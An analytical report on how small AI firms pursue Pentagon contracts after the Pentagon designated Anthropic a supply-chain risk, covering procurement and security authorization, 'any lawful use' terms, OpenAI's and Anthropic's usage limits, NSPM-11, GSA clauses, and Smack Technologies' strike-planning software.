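# Small AI firms and Pentagon contracts after the break with Anthropic

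## How the Pentagon buys AI, and how Anthropic lost its place

*Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026), a Reuters report by Mike Stone, covers small companies that sell artificial intelligence to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War). The trade newspaper Defense News carried it on 9 April 2026. The Pentagon had recently broken with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. Claude was then the only frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and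 it bars the supplier from certain contracts.

According to Stone, generals, combatant commanders and investors were now calling small defense AI firms that had struggled to get attention months before. The quarrel had strengthened the case for having more than one supplier, and the small firms were glad to offer their services. Besides bringing in money, a Pentagon contract can lead to work for other federal agencies and reassures commercial customers.

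Three chief executives supply nearly all of the evidence. Andrew Markoff runs Smack Technologies, a 19-person firm in El Segundo, California, that writes military planning software. Tyler Saltsman runs EdgeRunner AI, which makes models that work without a network connection. Tyler Sweatt runs Second Front, which helps other companies get their software onto secure Pentagon networks. All three gain if officers and investors believe that demand is surging. Saltsman said he suspected that the dispute had sped up a Space Force contract his company had waited on for more than a year, but he could not prove it.

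Stone cites two unnamed people on the Pentagon's side. One, an official, promised that the department would keep deploying frontier AI through "strong industry partnerships". The official didn't mention small firms, and could have said the same in almost any month of the previous year. The other, a technologist who had spoken to Reuters earlier, said the falling-out had forced the department to diversify its AI providers. That is more useful, but the department could diversify by signing Google and OpenAI as well as by signing a startup with 19 employees. Stone quotes no generals or investors and gives no dollar figure for any contract.

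Much of the success the executives describe is also early, consisting of calls, meetings and requests for demonstrations. A general's phone call is many steps away from a program that soldiers use every day.

### From prototype to regular use

A small firm usually starts with a prototype contract, an agreement to build and test a first version with no promise of a larger purchase. This is often an "other transaction agreement", which avoids the Federal Acquisition Regulation. *Defence AI*, an article on the British trade site Calibre Defence, describes it as a flexible but binding instrument that lets the Pentagon pay for research and prototypes without all the regulations that govern its traditional contracts. The attraction is speed. The drawback, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is that each side's rights depend on who holds the contract, what kind of contract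 it is, and how the model reaches its user.

A working prototype does not automatically lead to a purchase. For regular use, the military needs a production contract, which must be funded from an existing budget line. Officials have to request that line, and Congress has to approve it, well before anyone can spend the money. Reuters reports that a Marine Corps purchase budgeted for fiscal year 2027 would come in October 2027 at the earliest, but fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. The error adds a year to the wait that the dispute supposedly spared Smack.

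Cloud software must also pass a security process, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out in *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). DISA, which writes the security rules for the Pentagon's networks, first evaluates the product and, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorization. Each product needs its own, and DISA can revoke it if the firm stops meeting the requirements. An official from the military customer then considers the risks of using the product with particular data for a particular purpose, and accepts them in writing. This written acceptance is the authorization to operate, and the software cannot run without it, even with DISA's provisional authorization.

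DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sets out what the program managers who buy cloud services must do too. They must choose the right sensitivity grade for their data and get approval for a business case that considers DISA's own cloud services. They also need a written agreement with the vendor that divides responsibility for security. A general who wants a product quickly therefore depends on a program manager who has time to do all this.

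The rigor of the review depends on the impact level (IL), the Pentagon's grade for the sensitivity of data that a cloud system may hold. DISA describes four levels. IL2 covers information cleared for public release and some other low-sensitivity unclassified material, and users reach it over the ordinary internet. IL4 covers "controlled unclassified information", which a law or policy requires agencies to protect, including data that directly supports military operations. IL5 covers unclassified data that needs stronger protection and unclassified national security systems. IL6 covers classified information up to Secret.

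Reuters's April report wrongly describes IL6 as giving access to "secret and top-secret data". DISA's guide stops at Secret and leaves anything higher to other policies. The industry also treats Top Secret as a separate level. LaRel Rogers, a marketing director at Second Front, lists the clearances of one client, the planning-software company Onebrief, as "IL5, IL6, Top Secret". So when EdgeRunner and Smack say they are racing toward higher classification levels, and EdgeRunner names IL6, they are seeking access to the Secret network. That access would be very valuable, but it would still exclude much of what the military keeps classified.

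DISA wrote these grades for cloud services, so they don't suit a program that runs on the military's own laptops very well. Such a program still needs an authorization to operate.

Tarn Logistics, a hypothetical company with 20 employees, illustrates the delays. It makes a program that plans truck convoys. It signs a prototype contract with the Army in January 2025 and delivers a working version at the end of September. The Army likes it, but fiscal 2026 starts the next day, and officials drafted that year's budget before they had seen the program. The first budget that can include it is fiscal 2027's, so the money arrives on 1 October 2026. Because convoy routes are Secret, Tarn also needs IL6 authorization, and it begins the security review the day after delivery.

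Saltsman told Reuters that the review to reach IL6 normally takes 18 months or longer, but that the military had told EdgeRunner it could be done in three. Second Front advertises a client that reached IL6 in under 12 months. Each figure is assumed to include the final signature.

| Length of review | Review ends | Money available | Regular use can begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | end of March 2027 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
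| 12 months | end of September 2026 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| 3 months | end of December 2025 | October 2026 | October 2026 |

In the slow case, Tarn takes 27 months to go from its first contract to regular use, and it spends nine of them building the product. It has to pay 20 salaries through the other 18, which is one reason small defense firms care so much about investors. Shortening the review from 18 months to 12 saves six months, but shortening it further to three saves no more time, because Tarn then has an approved product and no buyer with money. The three-month review helps only if someone in the Army also finds funds in the current year's budget.

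The difference between a faster review and earlier funding matters for every claim that the break with Anthropic sped things up. An enthusiastic commander can move a review to the front of the queue, but moving money forward by a year is harder. It also leaves better evidence, because there will be a contract.

### Second Front and the business of getting approved

A firm like Tarn can pay for help with the review. Second Front says it reduces the barriers between commercial technology and the defense and national security communities. Its main product, Game Warden, is a platform where other companies deploy their software for government customers.

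A company might pay for that because, under DISA's rules, an application that runs on another company's authorized cloud service inherits that service's compliance. Reviewers don't have to reassess the underlying service, but they still have to assess the application, which needs its own provisional authorization. Using a platform therefore shortens the wait for approval but doesn't eliminate it. If the platform loses its authorization, the applications on it may lose theirs too.

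Second Front says it had good results before the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out. It obtained DISA's provisional authorization for IL5 in 2025 and says it delivered software that year in environments up to "IL6 and beyond". Integrate, the client that reached IL6 in under 12 months, later won a $25 million award under a federal program for small businesses. Another client, Sustainment, got its accreditation in 58 days. These examples are advertisements, for which companies pick their best cases. Sustainment's impact level isn't given either, so its 58 days can't be fairly compared with the 18 months that Saltsman gave for IL6.

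Sweatt told Reuters that his company had seen "a massive increase in demand from customers and the government" since the designation. He said customers were coming to him because the Pentagon was approaching them and wanted software deployed quickly. In some ways he is better placed than Markoff or Saltsman to notice a rise in demand across the field, because he sees orders from many companies rather than just one. But he gave no count of new customers, revenue figures or comparison with earlier months to show how large the increase was.

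One later event does fit his account. In May 2026 Second Front (2026) announced that it would put Game Warden on the Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret systems of DAF CLOUDworks, a Department of the Air Force cloud program. The deal is a real gain for Second Front and came at the right time, but it expands an existing partnership, and the company was already collecting authorizations a year earlier. It could easily have happened without any quarrel over Claude.

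### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic started with a prototype contract, as the small firms did. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) shows that the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to Anthropic at signing, about one percent of the ceiling, and the same amount to Google. A month later, HigherGov's database entry *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* still showed about $2.0 million committed to Anthropic, on an agreement that runs to July 2027.

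The Pentagon was vague in public about what it was buying and did not specify the missions, as *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted. The details became public a year later, when a lawsuit produced the more than 400 pages behind The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The contracts describe something closer to a standing relationship than a software sale. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models, and take part in tabletop exercises. In return they could receive test data and briefings on military operations and threats. A firm of 19 people could hardly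 staff such an arrangement, which shows how far small companies were from the position Anthropic was about to lose.

Anthropic had a head start among the four. When it announced the award, it said Claude was already part of working systems on classified networks through Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified operations. Claude had reached those networks inside another company's approved product, much as a Second Front client does. Google, OpenAI and xAI were in the same pilot program, but as late as March 2026 the military was not yet using their models on classified systems, according to the New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

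That route had a weakness because, according to Lawfare, an AI company whose model sits inside a larger contractor's platform has different leverage from one with a direct Pentagon contract. To put Claude on classified networks under its own agreement, Anthropic needed an amendment to the 2025 contract. The Intercept reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while negotiating it.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about usage terms, the conditions on what a customer may do with a model. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted the contract to allow any lawful use, meaning that a vendor may not forbid a military use that the law permits. In January 2026, a strategy memo made this standard the Pentagon's general policy for AI contracts.

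The dispute over surveillance was about who would decide what counted as mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's position was that such surveillance is already illegal, so any lawful use would exclude it. On that view a written prohibition would be redundant, yet Anthropic insisted on one and the Pentagon fought hard to avoid it. A prohibition in the contract would give Anthropic its own grounds to object when it thought the military had crossed the line, whereas without one the government's lawyers would settle the matter. The two sides were further apart on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon wanted to keep as an option and Anthropic wanted to rule out.

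The talks began in late 2025 and soon went badly. In December Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, what would happen if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). By mid-February officials were openly considering a break, a senior administration official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The same article reported that the Pentagon was pressing all four companies for the same terms.

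Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on Tuesday 24 February, and the Pentagon set a deadline for that Friday. Anthropic held to its limits. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to do the same, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the day of the deadline that most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI reportedly finalized its own agreement for classified networks that same day, and it maintains that the agreement prohibits domestic surveillance.

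With the talks over, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon made the designation in March. The effect went beyond Anthropic's own contract, because companies that work for the Pentagon could in practice no longer use Claude in that work. For Anthropic this was a threat on a different scale from the $2 million it had been promised at signing. It had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, half of it in the month before, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). The company sued, and in late March a judge temporarily blocked the blacklisting. (Later rulings went both ways, the most recent of them for the Pentagon.)

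When Stone's report appeared, Anthropic was out of favor, but the order against it was on hold and the military was still using Claude. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in operations against Iran. The department was pursuing several large language models as alternatives. This created an opening for companies with a general-purpose model, but Smack sells planning software and Second Front sells an approval service.

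The Pentagon's reasons became clearer when emails between Michael and Amodei entered the court record late on 30 June 2026. The Wall Street Journal published them two days later in Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026), *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*. The emails show that the Pentagon wanted to make its own national-security decisions and use Claude as it saw fit, and would not accept a supplier's veto over particular uses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, also reads them as a fight over who sets the limits.

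That complaint differs from the formal one, that Anthropic endangered government systems. The formal complaint is hard to reconcile with the military's own conduct, since the military was still using Anthropic's products in operations against Iran in mid-March, after the designation. It may have done so partly because it depended on them. Insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok could need months to come close to matching them.

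## The demand that AI contracts allow any lawful use

The terms that Anthropic refused apply to every company that sells AI to the Pentagon, including the small ones. Hegseth set them out in the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

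The Pentagon does not appear to have published any such language by the deadline or in the five months since. Its lawyers may have sent wording to contracting officers privately, but a small company preparing a bid has no official wording to show its lawyer. It has Hegseth's memo, some extracts that OpenAI has published from its own contract, and the ordinary rules on cybersecurity, data rights, export controls and supply chains. According to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), those rules make up most of "AI contracting".

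The missing text matters because "any lawful use" could mean two different things. It could be a license, in which the vendor promises not to forbid any legal use, or a promise of performance, in which the vendor must supply a model that does anything legal a soldier asks. A company that puts no conditions on its customers, but whose model won't answer questions about explosives, would meet the first requirement but not the second. The stricter reading is plausible, because The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract wording that asked for a model with very few refusals. OpenAI says it rejected that wording in draft.

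Two other orders in the memo affect small firms. Hegseth wants soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. This favors the big labs that release them. He also told program managers to keep their systems modular, so that an outside company can connect its product without the main contractor's help. This helps small firms, because a large contractor can otherwise keep them out by cooperating slowly.

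### What the law leaves open

A vendor that agrees to any lawful use accepts whatever limits the law sets. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, is the most detailed attempt to work out those limits. The post is anonymous and was not written by lawyers, but an expert in national security law was consulted for it, and most of the rules it describes are public.

On their account, an agency needs a court's permission to target an American, and it may not set out to collect Americans' communications in bulk. It may keep communications it picks up while targeting foreigners, as long as it searches them only for particular people. But the government can buy data from companies and analyze it more or less as it likes.

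The main exception, which covers some kinds of cell phone location data, comes from the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*. Investigators in that case had obtained location records from phone companies without a warrant. The court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a broker.

The cost of having people read purchased data used to limit what the government could do with it. AI removes that limit. The guest post gives the example of a model that searches a huge database of messages and assigns each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

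A difference in vocabulary helps to explain how the Pentagon could call mass surveillance of Americans illegal and still fight a written ban on it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government uses the term only for bulk searches of its databases, which it doesn't run, and calls building the databases "gathering". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* concludes more bluntly that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance legal and wants to keep the option. The difference in vocabulary is enough to explain the Pentagon's position, even if officials had no particular program in mind.

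There is less law on autonomous weapons. The guest authors know of no act of Congress that specifically regulates them. The main rule is a Pentagon policy from November 2012, Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action. Even so, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what the term means.

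The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the government has called it a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander who marks out an area and launches a drone into it has arguably already exercised judgment.

The Pentagon's argument for its standard is about who should decide how the military uses AI. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports Emil Michael's view that one private company can't be in charge of the military's rules and policies. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but Dario Amodei holds no elected office. An officer planning an operation also needs to know that a tool will still work if its supplier disagrees about a close legal question. Some critics of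 military AI share part of the Pentagon's concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying to see companies make decisions in warfare that are properly the duty of states.

Opponents argue that the law permits too much. Lawmakers and judges wrote the rules on purchased data before such data became easy to analyze, and the Pentagon wrote its own rule on autonomous weapons, interprets it and can change it. The guest authors add that soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, so a leader who expects refusal has to be careful. Machines that obey every order would remove that check.

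The argument that elected government should decide how the military uses AI is strongest where Congress has made a choice, as it did when it restricted wiretapping. It is weaker for weapons, because Congress has mostly left those decisions to the department that wants to use them. A company that declines to sell on certain terms also doesn't take the decision away from voters if the military can buy elsewhere. In February 2026, the military had no ready substitute for Claude on its classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal restricted it somewhat as a government policy would. More suppliers would weaken the Pentagon's complaint, but they would also make usage limits harder to keep, since a vendor that insists on them can lose the sale to one that doesn't.

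### Anthropic's two limits and OpenAI's cloud

Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons would have applied even where the law allowed such uses. OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February and explained the terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

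That list is longer than Anthropic's, but the contract language that OpenAI quoted is weaker than the list. It first lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that follow restate existing law. It bars the Pentagon from leaving the system in sole charge of an autonomous weapon only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

Anthropic sought a legal right to object, whereas OpenAI relies mainly on delivering its model in a way that lets it see and block forbidden uses. The Pentagon can reach the model only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag or block certain requests). OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over this software, will not install its models on drones or other local hardware, and will have staff with security clearances working alongside the military.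 It can also end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

The surveillance wording drew criticism at once, and Sam Altman went back to Michael to rework it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). On 2 March OpenAI announced new language barring the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. OpenAI added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use the system.

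The two sides had not formally signed the addition when Axios reported on it. In September an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines. He did not mention purchased data.

The contracts that The Intercept won in court do not settle how much control OpenAI has. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in the version dated 27 February. A readable clause provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside combatant commands and other units. This supports the company's claim about cleared staff but does not show that those staff can stop anything.

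The papers for Google and xAI have no oversight section. Those companies might have asked for less, or the papers may be too early to contain such a section. The Intercept is still waiting for the other classified-network contracts and has so far received only OpenAI's.

The Intercept concludes that OpenAI's deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. This is a fair reading of the opening sentence, but it goes too far on purchased data if the final contract includes the 2 March wording, because that wording prohibits something that existing law may well permit.

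### Purchased location data and a weapon that picks its own targets

Two hypothetical cases show how the terms would work in practice. In one, an Army office buys a year of phone location records on two million Americans from a data broker, then asks a model to list everyone who regularly visited certain addresses and where they live. In the other, a drone circles over a marked area, identifies vehicles as hostile and attacks them without human approval.

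| Case | Terms | Allowed? | Who decides? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location data | Any lawful use | Probably, but the law is unsettled | Government lawyers | Pentagon leaders, courts or Congress |
| Location data | Anthropic's limits | No | Anthropic and the Pentagon, or a judge if they disagree | Also Anthropic, if it finds out |
| Location data | OpenAI's terms | No, under the wording of 2 March | OpenAI and the Pentagon, under oversight terms that remain secret | Also OpenAI, by blocking requests or ending the contract |
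| Armed drone | Any lawful use | Yes, if it satisfies Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Pentagon leaders or Congress |
| Armed drone | Anthropic's limits | No | Anthropic and the Pentagon, or a judge if they disagree | Also Anthropic, if it finds out |
| Armed drone | OpenAI's terms | Not with the model on board; possibly with the model in the cloud | Mostly the Pentagon, whose policy sets when a human must be in control | Also OpenAI, if its software detects the use and may block it |

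Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Army's lawyers would have to conclude that *Carpenter* doesn't cover data that an agency buys, and they could do so in private. A court could overrule them, but only after someone learned about the list and showed that it had harmed them. The vendor might know more than anyone else outside the government, but the contract would give it no grounds to object.

Anthropic's limit would give it that ground, but it would still have to find out about the list. A company whose model runs on a classified network inside somebody else's product may see very little of how the model is used. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. If a chief executive can't answer that about one of the war's most notorious strikes, a contractual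 ban on quietly analyzing a database would be very hard to enforce.

OpenAI is better placed to notice, if its software works as the company describes. Its weak point is the wording of the ban, which covers "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking. Government lawyers have long experience distinguishing between seeking Americans' data and obtaining it incidentally. An office that collected data on two million Americans while looking for foreign agents could argue that it had not deliberately tracked any of them. That argument would be weak for the list of visitors to particular addresses.

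OpenAI says its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because it won't put the models on local hardware. But a person can fly an armed drone from thousands of miles away, and Astral Codex Ten points out that a model in the cloud could do the same. An enemy could jam the connection, so this method is less attractive against a capable opponent, though it would work well enough against a weaker one. Limiting the models to the cloud therefore rules out some autonomous weapons and makes others less practical.

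The remaining sentence, on human control, depends on Pentagon policy. OpenAI says that later policy changes can't loosen the contract, because it refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The expert the guest authors consulted was also very skeptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

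A small firm has fewer options than either company. If it writes Anthropic's limits into a bid, it will probably lose. OpenAI's method requires a cloud service, staff with security clearances and safety software that runs all the time. That method is useless to a company that sells an on-device model (one that runs on local hardware such as a laptop, without a network connection), because the company never sees what the customer asks. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but even if the Pentagon agreed, only a company with a cloud service could make much use of them. Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon's later deals with other AI companies appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models.

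### NSPM-11 and the power to switch a model off

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the principle beyond the Pentagon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government that do national security work. It directs them to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company is able to block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on unless the government knows and approves.

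This is a tougher demand than any lawful use. A company could permit every legal use in its contract and still violate NSPM-11 by keeping a remote off switch. OpenAI's terms, which predate the memorandum, seem especially hard to reconcile with it. The company's main protection is that it can update its classifiers as it sees fit, and an update that blocked a military use could count as degrading the system. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) refers to "prior approval", so OpenAI could presumably keep any safeguard that the government accepts, though it would then hardly have full discretion.

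The same rule is easy for some small firms to follow. A company that has installed its model on an Army laptop with no network connection cannot disable it. A company that runs its software as an online service, or checks licenses remotely, would have to change more to comply.

NSPM-11 also calls for technology from diverse suppliers, "large and small", but it reserves no money or contracts for small firms. A separate order gives agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from multiple vendors. Agencies could meet that goal with Google, OpenAI and xAI alone. NSPM-11 creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

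The provision on ending contracts is stronger. Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year. One unwelcome clause in a bid is hardly a repeated pattern, so the provision is narrower than Klare (2026) suggests in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, which reads it as a mandate to end any AI program with unauthorized corporate provisions. The order also covers contracts in which the offending company is only a subcontractor, so a startup that builds its product on a large lab's model could lose its contract because of the lab's behavior.

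Observers disagree about whether the memorandum restrains the military at all. Klare sees a more cautious policy and points to its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy advocacy group, dismisses the language on civil liberties as lip service. EPIC is more persuasive on surveillance, because under a ban on unlawful surveillance, government lawyers still decide whether analyzing the location data the Army has purchased is lawful.

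The important part for autonomous weapons is an order to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to a fierce argument in Washington over military AI. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), an alert from a law firm with government contractors as clients, warned that the update could radically change the American approach. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so vendors are signing contracts that refer to Pentagon policy without knowing what that policy will be.

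### Which rules reach a small vendor

Hegseth's memo and NSPM-11 are orders to officials. They apply to a company only when an official writes their requirements into a solicitation or contract, which Crowell & Moring expects to happen with NSPM-11. So far the government has published contract language on two related subjects, the protection of government data and political bias.

The rule on data comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that many agencies share. GSA issued a first draft on 6 March 2026, a week after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Ramish and Colson (2026), in *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns*, call the draft the first acquisition clause specifically about AI. It included a version of the Pentagon's standard, a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". The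 draft drew objections, and GSA retreated from that license in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Pentagon seems not to have published any wording of its own for people to object to.

The final GSA clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. It overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may also suspend use of a model at any time and test it for bias, truthfulness and safety.

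Because this is a GSA regulation, it binds the many Pentagon vendors that sell through GSA contracts. It does not automatically apply to contracts the Pentagon signs itself, which normally include the prototype agreements that small AI firms usually start with.

The Pentagon's own guidance came a day later, on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo from John Tenaglia, who oversees the department's contracting policy. The memo contains standardized contract language, as Hegseth had ordered in January, but this language is meant to ensure that models are truthful and ideologically neutral, as an earlier executive order requires. Compliance with those principles is mandatory, though each part of the Pentagon can adapt the wording to the purchase. Vendors of language models will have to supply documents showing that their product complies. The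 guidance therefore applies to small Pentagon vendors more directly than the GSA clause does.

Both sets of rules are awkward for companies that build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. Suppose Tarn Logistics, the hypothetical maker of convoy-planning software, downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on Army manuals and sells the result.

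Tenaglia's templates would lead the Army to ask how the model reaches its answers on factual and political questions. Tarn can describe its own training and run its own tests, but it knows little about how the original developer chose the data. The guidance makes some allowance for contractors whose place in the supply chain or relationship with the developer limits the information available to them. The contracting officer would decide how much allowance Tarn gets.

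If Tarn also sells through GSA, it takes on several more duties. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, a contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours, make its best efforts to vet subcontractors, and document that it did so. It must also report any change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance within seven days, so a company that updates its model often has to test each update well enough to detect such changes.

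The most contentious issue for these firms has been where a model comes from. JD Supra's *AI for GSA Contractors* reports that GSA's first draft prohibited all foreign AI components, including those of foreign open-source models. The final clause still has requirements on foreign control, but contractors needn't pass them down to the makers of "fully open" models, whose code, training data and parameters are all public. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models. Tarn would therefore have to investigate the ownership and origin of such a model, even though its maker may never have heard of Tarn.

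Industry did win one important change. Over the summer Nvidia objected that the draft put duties on developers who publish a model and never handle government data (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia argued that the clause would shut open models out of government contracts because such developers couldn't meet those duties. The final version passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If Tarn runs the model on its own or the Army's machines, the original developer seems to fall outside the clause. Tarn is still responsible for the product, including the parts it didn't build. Palantir, which has far more lawyers than a firm of 20, had called that sort of responsibility irrational.

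Allowing any lawful use is the easiest of these demands for Tarn to meet, because it has no policy against military uses to give up and would welcome the sale. But it needs to read the license on the model it downloaded, since some open-weight licenses restrict use and Tarn can't waive another party's conditions.

The paperwork is the larger burden. ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers, asked GSA to recognize the disproportionate effect on small businesses and give them technical help. Neither GSA nor the Pentagon seems to have published an estimate of the cost, but most of it would be staff time. At Tarn, that probably means taking an engineer off convoy planning to document a model the company didn't train.

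## Smack Technologies and its battle-planning software

Smack Technologies makes software that plans air and missile strikes. Its position is much like that of the hypothetical Tarn Logistics, whose software plans truck convoys. Andrew Markoff, the chief executive, and Clint Alanis, the chief operating officer, founded Smack in 2024. Both had served in the Marine Raiders, the Marine Corps' special operations force. The main product, Omega, helps a headquarters decide what to strike, with what, and in what order. A second product, Alpha, which is still in development, is a forearm display that would give troops in the field similar help.

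Markoff traces the idea to 2016, when he worked on the campaign to retake the Iraqi city of Mosul. He had thousands of potential targets and few weapons, according to Military Times' *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (2026), and constantly had to judge whether a target was worth a bomb he might need an hour later. In a newsletter interview, Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*, he says his task force planned in PowerPoint and on whiteboards, and crashed its file-sharing system every morning by uploading the results. When Alanis was about to retire from the Marines in 2023, he told Markoff that nothing had changed.

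### How Omega builds and repairs a plan

Smack showed Military Times a 14-minute demonstration that it usually keeps for generals. A commander uploads intelligence reports and planning documents, then selects the relevant units and boundaries. Omega generates a high-level plan with detailed tasks. It offers several options with the pros and cons of each, and the staff can adjust them. During the operation, officers can add new intelligence, inventories or weather forecasts and change the plan accordingly.

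Military staffs plan on three timescales: the next one to six months, the next one to four days, and right now. Smack started with the Marine Corps on the longest, the Air Force on the middle one and the Navy on the shortest. It is now connecting the three so that an officer who changes a strike at short notice can see how that affects next month's plan.

A small invented operation shows what the software has to work out. At 06:00 a commander wants to destroy a radar, a mobile missile launcher and a fuel depot. The launcher will drive away at 07:00. A ship has one missile, which takes 20 minutes to reach the radar. Two jets have one bomb each. Jet A is 15 minutes from the launcher and 25 from the depot, while Jet B is 25 minutes from the launcher and 15 from the depot. The radar covers the last ten minutes of any flight to the launcher or depot, so neither jet can begin that stretch until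 the radar is destroyed. To confirm each hit, the only drone must be over the target when the weapon arrives. It starts at the radar and takes ten minutes to fly from one target to the next.

The missile has to destroy the radar, because the jets can't get near it. It hits at 06:20. Jet A leaves at 06:15, enters the radar's range just as the missile hits, and meets the drone over the launcher at 06:30. Jet B leaves at 06:25 and meets the drone over the depot at 06:40. The jets could swap targets and keep to the same times, but they would burn more fuel.

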